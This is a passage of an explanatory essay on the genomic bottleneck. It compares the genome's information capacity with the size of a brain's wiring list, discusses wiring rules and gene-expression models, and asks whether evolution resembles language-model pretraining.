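# The genomic bottleneck: does evolution pass on learning rules or learned knowledge?

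## Genomes, synapses and the argument in outline

The genomic bottleneck is the limit that a small genome puts on how much information about a brain's wiring can pass from one generation to the next. The human genome comes to less than a gigabyte, while a list of every connection in an adult human brain would take up hundreds of terabytes. Neuroscientists ask how animals can do so much at birth despite this mismatch. People who work on artificial intelligence ask whether evolution did for humans what the first, data-heavy stage of training does for a language model. The two groups often draw different conclusions from the same numbers, mostly because of the assumptions they add.

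### Letters, synapses and weights

DNA is a chain of nucleotides, small chemical units that come in four types, written A, C, G and T. Picking one of four takes two yes-or-no answers, so a nucleotide carries at most 2 bits. It carries less where the same few letters keep repeating, because the next letter then adds almost no new information. DNA has two strands, but each letter determines its partner on the opposite strand, so a base pair, the unit geneticists use to measure genomes, also carries at most 2 bits rather than 4. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, apply this to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose genome has about 10^8 base pairs and so can hold up to 2 × 10^8 bits, or 25 megabytes.

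A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Its strength is roughly how much the first neuron's activity raises or lowers the second's chance of firing. A full description of a brain's wiring must therefore include which neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

Artificial neural networks loosely imitate this arrangement. Their units stand in for neurons, and each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which stands in for the strength of a synapse. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) notes that a network of N units, each connected to every other, has N thresholds and N² weights, or N + N² adjustable numbers. With a thousand units that is about a million numbers, nearly all of them weights. These numbers specify the whole network, so engineers routinely copy everything a network has learned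 by copying them. Parents cannot pass on what they have learned this way. As the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a model's weights are in effect its brain, and no brain exists in the sperm or the egg, so each generation has to grow one.

A set of wiring rules guides this growth. Each rule is a compact instruction that determines many connections at once during development. In the simplest example, used by Zador and also by Shuvaev and colleagues, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This rule is enough to specify a grid of any size, though the grid is not very interesting.

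### Priors and learning rules

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever a learner brings to its data that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say the next number is 10, but a curve with five adjustable coefficients can pass through those four points and then take any value, including 42. The data don't rule this out, so a solver who arrives at 10 must already favour straight lines. An animal's prior has to come from its genome, but much of the genome deals with livers, skin and the upkeep of cells. The usable prior is the part of the genome's information that affects how a brain grows, behaves and learns.

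A learning rule, also called a plasticity rule in neuroscience, determines how experience changes the strength of connections. The textbook example in animals is Hebbian learning, in which the synapse between two neurons grows stronger when they tend to be active together. Artificial networks mostly use gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error on the latest examples, then makes that change. A learning rule can be short even for a large brain, because the same instruction can apply at billions of synapses.

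A learner also needs a goal. In animals, this comes from the reward function, the innate signals, such as sweetness and pain, that mark outcomes as good or bad. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) adopt a scheme that describes any learning system, brain or machine, by its architecture, its learning rule and its loss function, the quantity that learning reduces. They add that one might also list the environment that supplies the data. Below, "learning machinery" means the learning rule and the reward function, together with whatever architecture they need to work.

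What an animal inherits can affect both its innate performance and its learning speed, and people arguing about the bottleneck often confuse the two. Innate performance is how well an animal or a network does a task before any experience of it. Learning speed is how fast performance improves with experience, whatever the starting level. A foal that stands and walks within hours of birth has high innate performance at walking. A child who picks up a previously unknown word after hearing it a couple of times has high learning speed. Shuvaev and colleagues treat the two as separate processes but expect natural selection to favour both.

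### Two loops, and the comparison with pretraining

The word "learning" causes confusion here because two fields define it differently. In neuroscience it means a lasting change in behaviour that results from an individual's experience. In work on artificial networks it means extracting statistical regularities from data and storing them in the network's parameters. This broader definition isn't limited to a single lifetime, so it also covers evolution, which Zador describes as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that runs over generations, with the number of offspring as its reward signal.

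This gives two nested optimization processes. The outer loop is evolution, which works on genomes across generations. The inner loop, which evolution shapes, is learning within one lifetime. In Zador's example, the ancestors of a fruit-eating animal could have evolved a tendency to look for trees, because fruit has grown on trees for a very long time, but each individual must learn where the fruit groves are in its own valley. Learning changes synapses directly, whereas evolution can change them only through the genome and the wiring rules in it.

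Pretraining is the first, data-heavy stage of training an AI model, and its result is stored directly in the model's weights. A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Later stages of training start from the pretrained weights. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, told Patel that pretraining does two separate things. It gives the model a great deal of knowledge, and it develops internal circuits that let the model work on new material, for example by learning a pattern from examples in its prompt.

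An artificial network that starts from random weights must get from training both what an animal inherits from its ancestors and what it learns in its own life. Zador remarks that "supervised learning", the standard name for training on examples with the right answers attached, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". The last step of the argument concerns whether pretraining corresponds to the outer loop, the inner loop, or some mixture of the two.

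### From chemical tags to a bottleneck

The worry that heredity has too little room for a nervous system is much older than this comparison. Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested around 1900 that chemical signals steer growing nerve fibres, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Roger Sperry later turned the suggestion into a theory of how fibres find their partners. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* describes the experiments behind the theory, in which he rotated the eyes of fish and amphibians and the animals then saw the world upside down indefinitely. Experience did not correct the inversion, and it persisted even when he cut the optic nerve and let it grow back. He concluded that nerve cells acquire chemical identification tags early in development and form lasting connections only with cells whose tags match. Later work on the bottleneck cites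 Sperry (1963), *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections*, for this idea.

There seem to be too few proteins to give every neuron its own tag. *Ten3–Lphn2-mediated target selection across the extended hippocampal network* compares the human brain's roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections with about 3,000 kinds of cell-surface protein that could guide them. One proposed solution is that the same proteins do the same job in several places. *Revisiting chemoaffinity theory* explains that Sperry's own theory included another, in which a label varies smoothly across a sheet of tissue. If one gradient runs across the retina and a corresponding one runs across the region that receives its fibres, each fibre can find its place from the local concentrations, which produces an ordered map. Biologists later identified molecules that work this way, the Eph receptors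 and their partners, the ephrins. This is a wiring rule in the sense above, with a few molecules arranging many fibres. The idea is still in use, and *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients* reports gradients of gene activity in the mouse brain that capture major aspects of its wiring.

A review of Gary Marcus's book *The Birth of the Mind* summarises the "gene shortage" argument of Paul Ehrlich of Stanford: the human genome has only about 30,000 genes, too few to account for the brain's complexity, so genes cannot matter very much to the making of a mind. Marcus's book disputes that conclusion.

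Counting genes is a poor way to measure the problem. Shuvaev and colleagues note that if each tag is either present or absent, N neurons need only log₂ N tags for each neuron to have a unique combination. For 10^11 neurons that is 37 tags, well within the number of surface proteins available. Labelling the neurons therefore takes few tags, and most of the information is needed to specify which labelled cell connects to which.

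Zador's 2019 paper expressed the mismatch in bits and named it the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev and colleagues, with Zador as a co-author, say the mismatch was "long recognized" and cite Sperry's 1963 paper, among others. The newer work adds a link to machine learning. Zador compares the limited genome to a regularizer, which engineers use to keep a model simple so that it will work on new cases. He suggests that the limit may even be useful.

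### The argument, step by step

The version of the argument that matters for AI goes further than Zador's. Written out in full, it has six steps.

1. **The genome's capacity is small.** The human genome has about three billion letters, at no more than 2 bits each. (Patel speaks of three gigabytes, which is what the genome takes up if every letter gets a whole byte, as in a text file.)
2. **Listing the brain's connections needs far more.** Even a bare record of which neuron connects to which, with the strengths left out, is vastly larger than the genome.
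3. **So the genome holds rules, not a list.** Development follows these rules and produces a brain from them.
4. **So most of the detail in an adult brain comes from development and experience.** The genome does not specify it connection by connection.
5. **So what evolution passes on is learning machinery, not knowledge.** Each person acquires the knowledge afresh.
6. **So evolution is not pretraining.** Pretraining hands a model knowledge directly, in its weights, and evolution has no means of doing that.

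The first three steps are in Zador's paper. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) partly supports the fifth. In its account, the genome specifies a developmental process that builds a brain able to learn from its environment. But it also describes brains as starting with strong inductive biases that hold evolutionary knowledge in compressed form, so it supports only a weaker version of step 5 than the one above. Patel states the last two steps most clearly. He says evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge", which seems to him different from pretraining. He offered this as the best case for a view he had discussed with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but added that evolution and pretraining may be alike if pretraining also teaches a model how to learn.

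Steps 1 and 2 rest on counting. Step 3 follows if the count is right and the genome is the only substantial channel, and step 4 mostly explains what step 3 means. Step 5 needs at least two further premises, because a limit on how many bits pass through a channel does not determine what those bits are for.

One premise is that knowledge comes from experience rather than development. Step 4 mentions both, but step 5 leaves out development, which can fill in a great deal of structure without any experience. Zador's example is the wiring of the retina. The other premise is that knowledge is too bulky to compress. A rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes looks like knowledge about foxes, and we can't infer from the size of the whole wiring diagram how many bits it takes to specify that fear. Mineault and colleagues describe the genome as holding both innate priors and the mechanisms of learning.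 Zador himself holds that most animal behaviour is innate, citing how well animals function at birth or soon after. He uses the count to support step 3, that the genome must hold wiring rules rather than an explicit wiring diagram.

Step 6 is at least as uncertain as step 5, because it depends on step 5 and adds a premise about what pretraining is. If the essential feature of pretraining is that its results go directly into the weights, evolution is not a form of pretraining, since it can influence synapses only through a genome. If the essential feature is that a long, data-heavy process gives a learner a good starting point, the comparison may hold despite the bottleneck. Karpathy accepted Patel's point that the genome cannot store the brain's weights, and in the same answer called pretraining "crappy evolution". He was comparing the two by their result, which is a system ready for further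 learning.

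## Why the genome must hold rules instead of a list of connections

The argument starts by comparing the size of the genome with the amount of information needed to list every connection in the brain. For humans, the list is so much larger than the genome that no reasonable change to the estimates would make it fit. But a brain can grow without such a list, so we also need to know what other kind of instructions could build one.

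### Sizing the list

Zador assumes that the human genome has 3 × 10^9 nucleotides. At 2 bits each, that makes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, which he rounds up to about a gigabyte. He assumes that the brain has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections, or a thousand per neuron. Recording a connection means identifying which of the 10^11 neurons it goes to, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37, bits. The whole list therefore needs 10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or around 460 terabytes.

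That is about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls the genome "at least six orders of magnitude too small", which slightly overstates his own figures, since six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. The difference doesn't affect his argument. He also says that neurons have more than a thousand synapses each, and at two thousand the ratio would pass a million.

The calculation leaves out the strength of each connection. Zador estimates that strengths would add only a few bits per synapse, because synapses are noisy and the brain probably doesn't set their strengths very precisely. The calculation also includes unnecessary bits, because it lists each neuron's thousand targets in a particular order, which has nothing to do with the wiring. Ignoring the order reduces the information needed per synapse from 37 bits to about 28, and the ratio falls to roughly 470,000.

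Other published figures differ mostly because they are based on different numbers of neurons and synapses. In his lecture slides *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, Koulakov counts only the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and gets 400 terabytes. Shuvaev and colleagues also count only the cortex but give only a lower bound. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's news item *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* quotes Koulakov as giving a figure of 280 terabytes and a 400,000-fold compression.

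| Source | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Wiring list | Genome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | 10^11 (whole brain) | 10^3 | 460 TB | 750 MB | 620,000 |
| Koulakov | 10^10 (cortex) | 10^4 | 400 TB | 1 GB | 400,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | 10^10 (cortex) | not given | at least 10^15 bits (125 TB) | about 10^9 bits (125 MB) | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | not given (cortex) | not given | 280 TB | about 700 MB, if the ratio is right | 400,000 |

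Zador's estimate for the brain and Koulakov's for the cortex use the same number of synapses, 10^14, because Koulakov assumes a tenth as many neurons with ten times as many synapses each. Their totals differ only because naming a target takes fewer bits among 10^10 neurons (33 bits) than among 10^11. The 280 terabytes probably comes from ignoring the order of the targets, since doing so with the inputs on Koulakov's slides gives about 267 terabytes. The two figures of 400,000 agree partly by luck, because one is 400 terabytes divided by a full gigabyte and the other must be 280 terabytes divided by about 700 megabytes.

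*Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* makes a cruder version of this argument. It compares more than 10^14 synapses with 3 × 10^9 base pairs and concludes that DNA cannot contain the information about all the synapses. That is right if the genome had to list every connection, but synapses and base pairs are different units, and the comparison works only because there are so many more synapses than base pairs.

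The human genome has 6 × 10^9 bits and the brain has 10^11 neurons, which works out to one bit for every 17 neurons. That is too little to encode even one independent yes-or-no fact about each neuron, let alone its thousand partners. A genome 40 times the size of ours would still be about 15,000 times too small to hold a list of a human brain's connections. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. He takes this as a hint that evolution could have given humans more room and that the small genome may be an advantage.

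### The worm and the fly

The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to hold a full table of its neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible connection has 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10^4 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this with a genome of about 2 × 10^8 bits, which could hold the table about two thousand times over, and they allow a small extra factor for the strength of each synapse. Listing only the worm's 7,000 or so existing synapses takes fewer bits, around 58,000.

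The human genome is only about 30 times the size of the worm *C. elegans*'s, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons as the worm. A list of connections would grow even faster than the number of neurons, because identifying each target takes more bits when there are more neurons to choose from.

Zador puts the worm at one extreme, where the genome can encode a lookup table that development turns into a circuit. He points out that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table would fit in the worm's genome, but that doesn't mean the worm has one. Wiring rules can also produce such similar wiring, and some evidence, discussed below, suggests that the worm uses them.

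The fruit fly is a harder case. This illustrative calculation uses round numbers of about the right size for a fly: 100,000 neurons, 50 million synapses, and a genome of 150 million base pairs, or 3 × 10^8 bits. Identifying a synapse's target neuron takes about 17 bits, so a list of every synapse would take 8.3 × 10^8 bits. That is nearly three times what the genome can hold, so the fly appears to have a bottleneck.

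However, one neuron often makes many synapses onto the same partner, so a list of every synapse repeats the same pairs many times. Suppose the 50 million synapses join only 3 million distinct pairs of neurons. Naming each pair once takes 5 × 10^7 bits, and recording how many synapses it has takes another 5 bits per pair. The total is 6.5 × 10^7 bits, about a fifth of the genome, so on this count the fly has no bottleneck. A list would fill the genome at around 18 million entries, which is fewer than the number of synapses but more than the number of pairs.

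I would count connected pairs of neurons, since the question is which neurons connect to which, and the number of synapses in a pair only measures the strength of the connection. By either count, a brain of this size is near the limit of what a genome could list, so it would be rash to base a general claim about inheritance on it.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, however many partners each neuron has. Even if all of a neuron's thousand synapses went to a single partner, the list would need 37 bits per neuron to identify that partner, which for 10^11 neurons is about 600 times what the genome holds. If the list had a separate entry for each synapse, at Zador's figure of a thousand per neuron, the genome could hold the connections of a brain with about 330,000 neurons.

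### An arbitrary diagram and a real one

All of these calculations estimate the size of the list as if any neuron might connect to any other, with no pattern that could shorten it. Shuvaev and colleagues say only that the genome is too small to specify the connectivity of an *arbitrary* circuit. A real brain's wiring is not arbitrary, and a wiring diagram with a pattern can have a very short description. For example, you can describe all 64 squares of a chessboard by giving the color of one corner and saying that squares sharing an edge have different colors.

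The most obvious pattern is that neurons mostly connect to others nearby. If each human neuron's thousand partners were all among its ten thousand nearest cells, instead of anywhere in the brain, specifying each synapse would take just under 5 bits instead of 37. The full list would still be 78,000 times too long for the genome.

Proximity also doesn't fully determine which neurons connect. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* reports that most worm neurons connect to only about half of the neurons they touch or lie close to, and that this half is much the same from animal to animal. Something other than proximity therefore reliably determines which neighbours connect.

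In the mammalian cortex, which neurons connect depends in large part on cell type. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review recent reconstructions of cortical tissue, including a complete column of mouse cortex and a cubic millimetre of human cortex. They find that neurons normally connect according to cell type, and that the closeness of axons and dendrites is not enough to predict a connection. For example, one class of inhibitory neuron contacts the cell bodies of nearby pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Another contacts the far ends of their dendrites, and a third mostly contacts other inhibitory neurons. The same arrangements recur across cortical areas and mammalian species, with some local variations.

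Granier and colleagues work out how much this kind of repetition saves. They imagine a small cortex with 10 areas, 10 cell types, and 100 neurons of each type in each area, so 10,000 neurons in all.

- A table of every possible connection between single cells has 10^8 entries of one bit each.
- If the rule is the same for all cells of a given type in a given area, the table needs only 100 × 100 entries. With four possible kinds of connection, at 2 bits per entry, that makes 20,000 bits.
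- If every pair of areas also uses one of four standard blueprints, it takes 800 bits to write down the four blueprints and 200 bits to say which pair of areas uses which. The total is 1,000 bits.

(The paper prints larger totals, 10^10, 2 × 10^5 and 2,000 bits, but its own formulas and values give the ones above.)

The saving here is 100,000-fold, which is not far from what the human brain needs. It depends on the number of neurons, which affects only the size of the table of single cells. With a thousand neurons of each type instead of a hundred, that table would grow a hundredfold and the other descriptions would stay the same size. When wiring follows cell type, the ratio between the size of the list and the size of the rules grows without limit as neurons are added. So a ratio of 620,000 doesn't measure how difficult the genome's task is, and it certainly doesn't measure how much the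 animal has left to learn.

The short description is accurate only where connections follow the pattern, and some connections in the cortex do not. Granier and colleagues note that cells of a single genetic type in one area of mouse cortex divide into groups that project to different sets of other areas. Pyramidal cells of the same type also tend to connect with those that respond to similar things or are often active together. A table of types can't specify either of these facts without finer types or a further rule. It specifies that cells of type A contact cells of type B, but distance, activity or chance determines which particular cells connect.

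### How a growing brain follows rules

A short rule can describe a very capable network. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation. Biological wiring rules are also compact, and billions of cells carry them out by dividing, moving and making contact with one another.

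Part of that work is giving each neuron an identity. Labels for 10^11 neurons would take 37 bits each, far more in total than the genome can hold. The genome doesn't need to store them, because cell division generates them. If one cell and all its descendants keep dividing in two, 37 rounds produce more than 10^11 cells, and each cell's path through the family tree is a unique 37-bit address. *Constructive connectomics* builds on this idea to examine how a few progenitor cells can grow into a brain with the connections typical of its species. At each division, the daughters can differ from their mother and from each other in which genes are active. The paper proposes that the resulting patterns of gene activity form a map that axons use to find their way. Koulakov likewise notes on his slides that the genome can encode networks of any size because it doesn't store the labels.

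Cells also get information from their position. According to *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks*, the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that the early cortex carries a "protomap" of its future areas. Signals from centres in the embryo indicate each cell's position, and visual, motor and other areas develop accordingly. The gradients that Sperry proposed for the retina work on the same principle at a smaller scale.

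*Midline Signalling Systems Direct the Formation of a Neural Map* shows that two guidance molecules, Slit and Netrin, organise the dendrites of the fruit fly's motor neurons into an orderly map. The molecules are released at the midline of the body. Dendrites receive signals from other neurons, but the map forms even without the neurons that will later connect to them, so those neurons can't be supplying the pattern. The paper calls the map "hard-wired", but adds that in most systems circuits form through a combination of genetic specification and self-organisation.

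Once an axon has reached the right region, it must connect to the right cells, and often to a particular part of each cell. Blockus and Polleux (2021), in *Developmental mechanisms underlying circuit wiring*, attribute this precision to the combined action of membrane receptors, secreted cues, and components of the material between cells. They think it is still largely unknown how these molecules produce a whole wiring diagram.

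#### A model of the worm's wiring

*Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021) describes the Genetic Connectome Model, which comes from earlier work and calculates which neurons connect to each other. The model has three tables.

- **X** records which neurons express which genes. With N neurons and G genes it has N rows and G columns, with a 1 where the neuron expresses the gene and a 0 where it doesn't.
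- **O** records which genes are compatible. It has G rows and G columns, with a 1 where the product of one gene on the sending neuron and the product of another on the receiving neuron favour a synapse.
- **W** is the wiring diagram, with N rows and N columns.

The model computes the wiring from the other two tables:

W = H(X O Xᵀ)

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and H turns every positive number into a 1 and everything else into a 0. So neuron i connects to neuron j if i expresses a gene compatible with one that j expresses.

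A single entry in O is a wiring rule. If 100 neurons express gene *a*, 200 express gene *b*, and the entry for *a* and *b* is 1, that one bit produces 20,000 connections. Barabási and Beynon report that the model's creators tested it on *C. elegans* by predicting the rules that encode the worm's gap junctions, which are direct channels between neighbouring neurons.

This is evidence that gene activity and a small set of compatibility rules can account for real wiring, but it doesn't by itself extend to large brains. Gap junctions are only one kind of connection, and the worm's entire wiring table would have fitted in its genome anyway. X also has a row for every neuron, so a genome that stored X directly would save some space but would still grow with the brain.

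Barabási and Beynon deal with this by letting position determine gene activity. In their extended model, each gene is active in a patch of the sheet of neurons, defined by a centre and a spread, and a neuron expresses whichever genes are active where it sits. The number of parameters then no longer depends on the number of neurons. Four overlapping patches are enough for quite varied wiring. A neuron that accepts inputs only from cells expressing the "blue" gene samples the top left corner of the sheet, one that requires both blue and red samples the top middle, and one that accepts blue or green samples the whole left side. Together such neurons can tile the sheet with small receptive areas. Engineers build this layout by hand into convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images.

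#### Copies and activity

Repeating a module takes even less genetic information, because after the first copy the genome only has to specify where the others go. Zador mentions the old conjecture that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and notes that the wiring of auditory cortex closely resembles that of visual cortex. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives an evolutionary reason to expect repeats. When a stretch of DNA duplicates by accident, a working genetic program becomes available for another use.

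Finally, neurons can refine their own wiring through their activity. *Sperry versus Hebb* describes how this works alongside chemical labelling in the pathway from the retina to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Chemical labels bring each axon to roughly the right place, and a Hebbian rule then sharpens the map. This sharpening can happen before the animal sees anything. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open. Neighbouring retinal cells fire together during a wave, and this shared timing carries enough information about which cells are neighbours for the rule to work. Shuvaev and colleagues say that similar use-dependent rules can produce orientation columns, the groups of cells in visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle.

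Spontaneous activity makes wiring rules hard to separate from learning rules. The synapses change by the same kind of rule that operates in learning, but the activity patterns driving the change come from the animal's own nervous system. Neuroscientists' definition of learning excludes this process because it involves no experience.

The rules in this part of the literature work well for generating grids, maps, layers and repeated filters. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that such rules don't usually produce networks capable of complex general computation, and that copies of a standard module can't directly encode an ability as specialised as a spider's web-building. Some inherited instructions must be sufficient, since spiders do build webs, but nobody has yet specified them.

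### The gene shortage

Paul Ehrlich used the gene-shortage argument described above against genetic determinism. According to Stanford Magazine's *Inquiring Minds* (2000), he argued that cultural evolution has influenced human behaviour much more than genetic evolution has. In *Genes, environments & behaviors* (2007), Ehrlich and Feldman complain that many people believe genes somehow program most of our behaviour into the brain.

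They may be right about behaviour, but the gene count is very weak evidence for their view. It would matter if each gene were responsible for one feature of the brain, as each line of a parts list is for one part. Gary Marcus replies that genes don't work like that. The review of *The Birth of the Mind* summarises him as rejecting the static picture of the gene as a blueprint. What a gene does depends on its context, and because genes affect one another through the proteins they produce, small differences can cascade into a very wide range of outcomes. *The Birth of the Mind by Gary Marcus (Book Review)*, a blog post, emphasises that genes act as interacting instructions, so the more genes there already are, the more a new one can do.

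The classic example of a gene as an instruction comes from *E. coli*. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes a set of genes that the bacterium switches on only when glucose is absent *and* lactose is present. This is a conditional statement, and animals chain many such statements together. A contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) discusses the gene *pax-6*, which sets off a cascade of 2,500 genes that together build an eye. Flies without it have no eyes, and when the biologist Walter Gehring activated it on a fly's antenna, an extra eye grew there. Nothing in *pax-6* resembles a description of an eye, and the same instructions build both the normal eyes and the extra one.

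Marcus (2018) says that over 90% of our genes are active in brain development, a significant number of them selectively. The same genes also help build other organs, so this figure does not measure how much of the genome's capacity is devoted to the brain.

Marcus's reply answers Ehrlich well, but it doesn't refute Zador's count. A set of 30,000 genes, each on or off, has 2^30,000 possible combinations. The genome can't attach an independent instruction to each one, because even 33 such genes have more combinations than the human genome has bits. Combining genes lets a small genome produce an enormous variety of cells and circuits, but it doesn't add to the genome's capacity, so the variety has to follow a pattern.

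According to the same contribution to Edge, it is hard to imagine nature giving a bird anything as detailed as a star atlas, because a typical bird probably has fewer than 50,000 genes and there are billions of stars. This is Ehrlich's style of argument, and I think it roughly works here, because the positions of the stars are a list that no rule available to a bird would generate. An eye or a cortical column is different because rules can generate it.

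### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney review the common metaphors for the genome. The genome isn't a blueprint, because a blueprint's parts correspond one to one with parts of the finished object, and it doesn't include the steps for building that object. A program, the metaphor that Ernst Mayr and, separately, François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced in 1961, does describe steps, but it suggests a readable series of commands with a fixed result. Most genes don't work like the simple genetic switch in *E. coli*. Their activity is graded and noisy, and each affects many others. A recipe is a closer match, because the cook leaves much of the work to chemistry and no two cakes turn out the same, but the metaphor is too vague to build a theory on.

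Their own proposal draws on the autoencoder, a machine-learning network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into a small set of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder expands them back into a picture. Because the middle layer is too small to hold every pixel, training pushes the network to learn what horses have in common. In a variational autoencoder, each latent variable is a range of values instead of a fixed one, so the decoder can also produce pictures of horses that were not in the training data.

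In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the narrow middle layer, and development is the decoder. The latent variables are the DNA letters. Some specify proteins and others form the sites where proteins bind, and together they determine how strongly each gene promotes or suppresses others. These gene networks have stable states, which correspond to cell types.

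In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington published a picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. The landscape is a sheet of canvas, and ropes run from its underside to pegs in the ground. Each peg represents a gene. Many ropes pull on any given point, and each gene pulls on many points, so no single peg corresponds to a particular valley. By the same reasoning, we should not expect to find a stretch of DNA for each connection between neurons.

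If every gene affects everything, how could natural selection change one trait without disrupting the rest? Mitchell and Cheney answer that the same problem arises in image generators, where it is manageable. In some models that produce faces, no single latent variable stands for age or glasses, but certain combinations of variables do, so one can change a face's age or add glasses and leave the other features alone. Similarly, animal breeders can shift one trait by selection without moving the average of all the others.

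Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge several of the analogy's limits. An artificial decoder is complete before it receives anything to decode, whereas an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops, with each new type of cell decoding the genome in a new way. They don't claim that the genome *is* a variational autoencoder. They also write about the form of the whole organism, without treating brains separately, and they don't measure how much the genome's model contains. One of their open questions is how much of that form the physics of cells produces by itself.

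Even so, the comparison with an autoencoder weakens the contrast between rules and knowledge that the bottleneck argument often relies on. An autoencoder trained on horses contains no pictures of horses, only a compact means of producing them, yet it seems to have stored something about horses. The genome could likewise hold knowledge in its rules. Mitchell and Cheney describe it as a historical record of information about the organism's form and its fit with its environment.

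### What the genome does not supply

An older objection is that the genome is not the only source of information. Ehrlich made a version of it in the Stanford Magazine piece, where he said that genes are "about as self-replicating as a printed page lying in a copying machine". Developmental Systems Theory, a school of thought in the philosophy of biology, generalises the point. Each animal inherits a cell, an environment and sometimes a culture along with its genome, and variation in any of them can change how it develops. On this view, the genome is one resource among many and has no special status.

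The argument from the genome's limited capacity would be much weaker if something else carried a great deal of information about wiring from parent to offspring. The egg cell does supply proteins that begin decoding the genome, and its chromosomes arrive packaged so that some stretches of DNA are accessible and others aren't. But Mitchell and Cheney point out that the mother's genome directed the making of those proteins, and that parental genomes directed the packaging. The egg would also need to hold hundreds of terabytes of information about neural wiring for offspring to inherit a list of connections this way, and nothing in their account suggests that it does.

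In a sense, physics contributes more than the egg. It determines how proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells stick together, so the genome doesn't have to specify how these happen. This is a large part of why the genome can be so short. But physics is the same for a cat and a dog, so it can't account for the inherited differences between them.

The environment can also supply information, because it varies. In some reptiles the temperature of the egg determines the animal's sex, and in many ants a single genome can produce a worker, a soldier or a queen. In these cases the environment supplies perhaps a bit or two of information, which selects among complex forms already specified by the genome. In ordinary learning, the environment supplies the content as well. Marcus calls the genome's contribution to the brain "prewiring" and the environment's "rewiring", and considers the evidence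 for both overwhelming.

Mitchell and Cheney end by conceding part of the objection. They allow that one could call the genome and the egg together the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part, but they maintain that the genome has a distinctive role as a store of information about form. That seems right to me, and it is all the capacity count requires. The count holds as long as no other inherited channel could carry the list of connections, even if the genome doesn't act alone.

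Chance is the contribution that people most often leave out. Genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still develop differently, because the molecular processes that build them are noisy. Barabási and Beynon list noise alongside partner choice and learning as a source of what neural systems can do, and mention that neurons splice some of their adhesion molecules partly at random, which gives cells of one type slightly different identities. A complete list of the connections in one adult brain would include those that arose by chance, each taking the full 37 bits. Some unknown share of those 460 terabytes is therefore neither inherited nor learned, so we can't calculate how much a person has learned by subtracting the genome from the list.

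## How much usable prior the genome could carry

The genome's 750 megabytes overstate what a brain could inherit. Much of the sequence makes no difference to the animal that carries it, and much of the rest builds other organs. Estimates of what is left often run together four different quantities:

- *Raw capacity* is the most that a genome of a given length could hold.
- The *constrained part* is the sequence that natural selection protects from change.
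- The *brain's share* is the portion of the constrained part that affects the nervous system.
- *Accumulated information* is the amount that selection could have put into the genome in the generations available.

The brain's share is part of the constrained portion, which is part of the raw capacity. Accumulated information is calculated separately, from births and deaths, and can be larger or smaller than the other quantities.

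### The part that selection protects

Mutations occur throughout the genome. Animals with a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so the original DNA letter tends to survive. Geneticists call this process purifying selection and describe the DNA under it as constrained. Sequence that can change without harm drifts over millions of years. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls the result a survivorship bias. If a stretch of DNA differs less between species than drift would predict, it has probably been doing something useful.

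Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for constraint using insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. They aligned pairs of mammal genomes and measured the stretches between neighboring mutations of this kind. If these mutations land at random and selection doesn't affect them, the lengths of the stretches follow a geometric distribution, in which each extra letter makes a stretch rarer by the same factor. Real genomes have many more long stretches than this distribution would produce. After subtracting a margin at each end of every long stretch, they attributed the surplus to selection.

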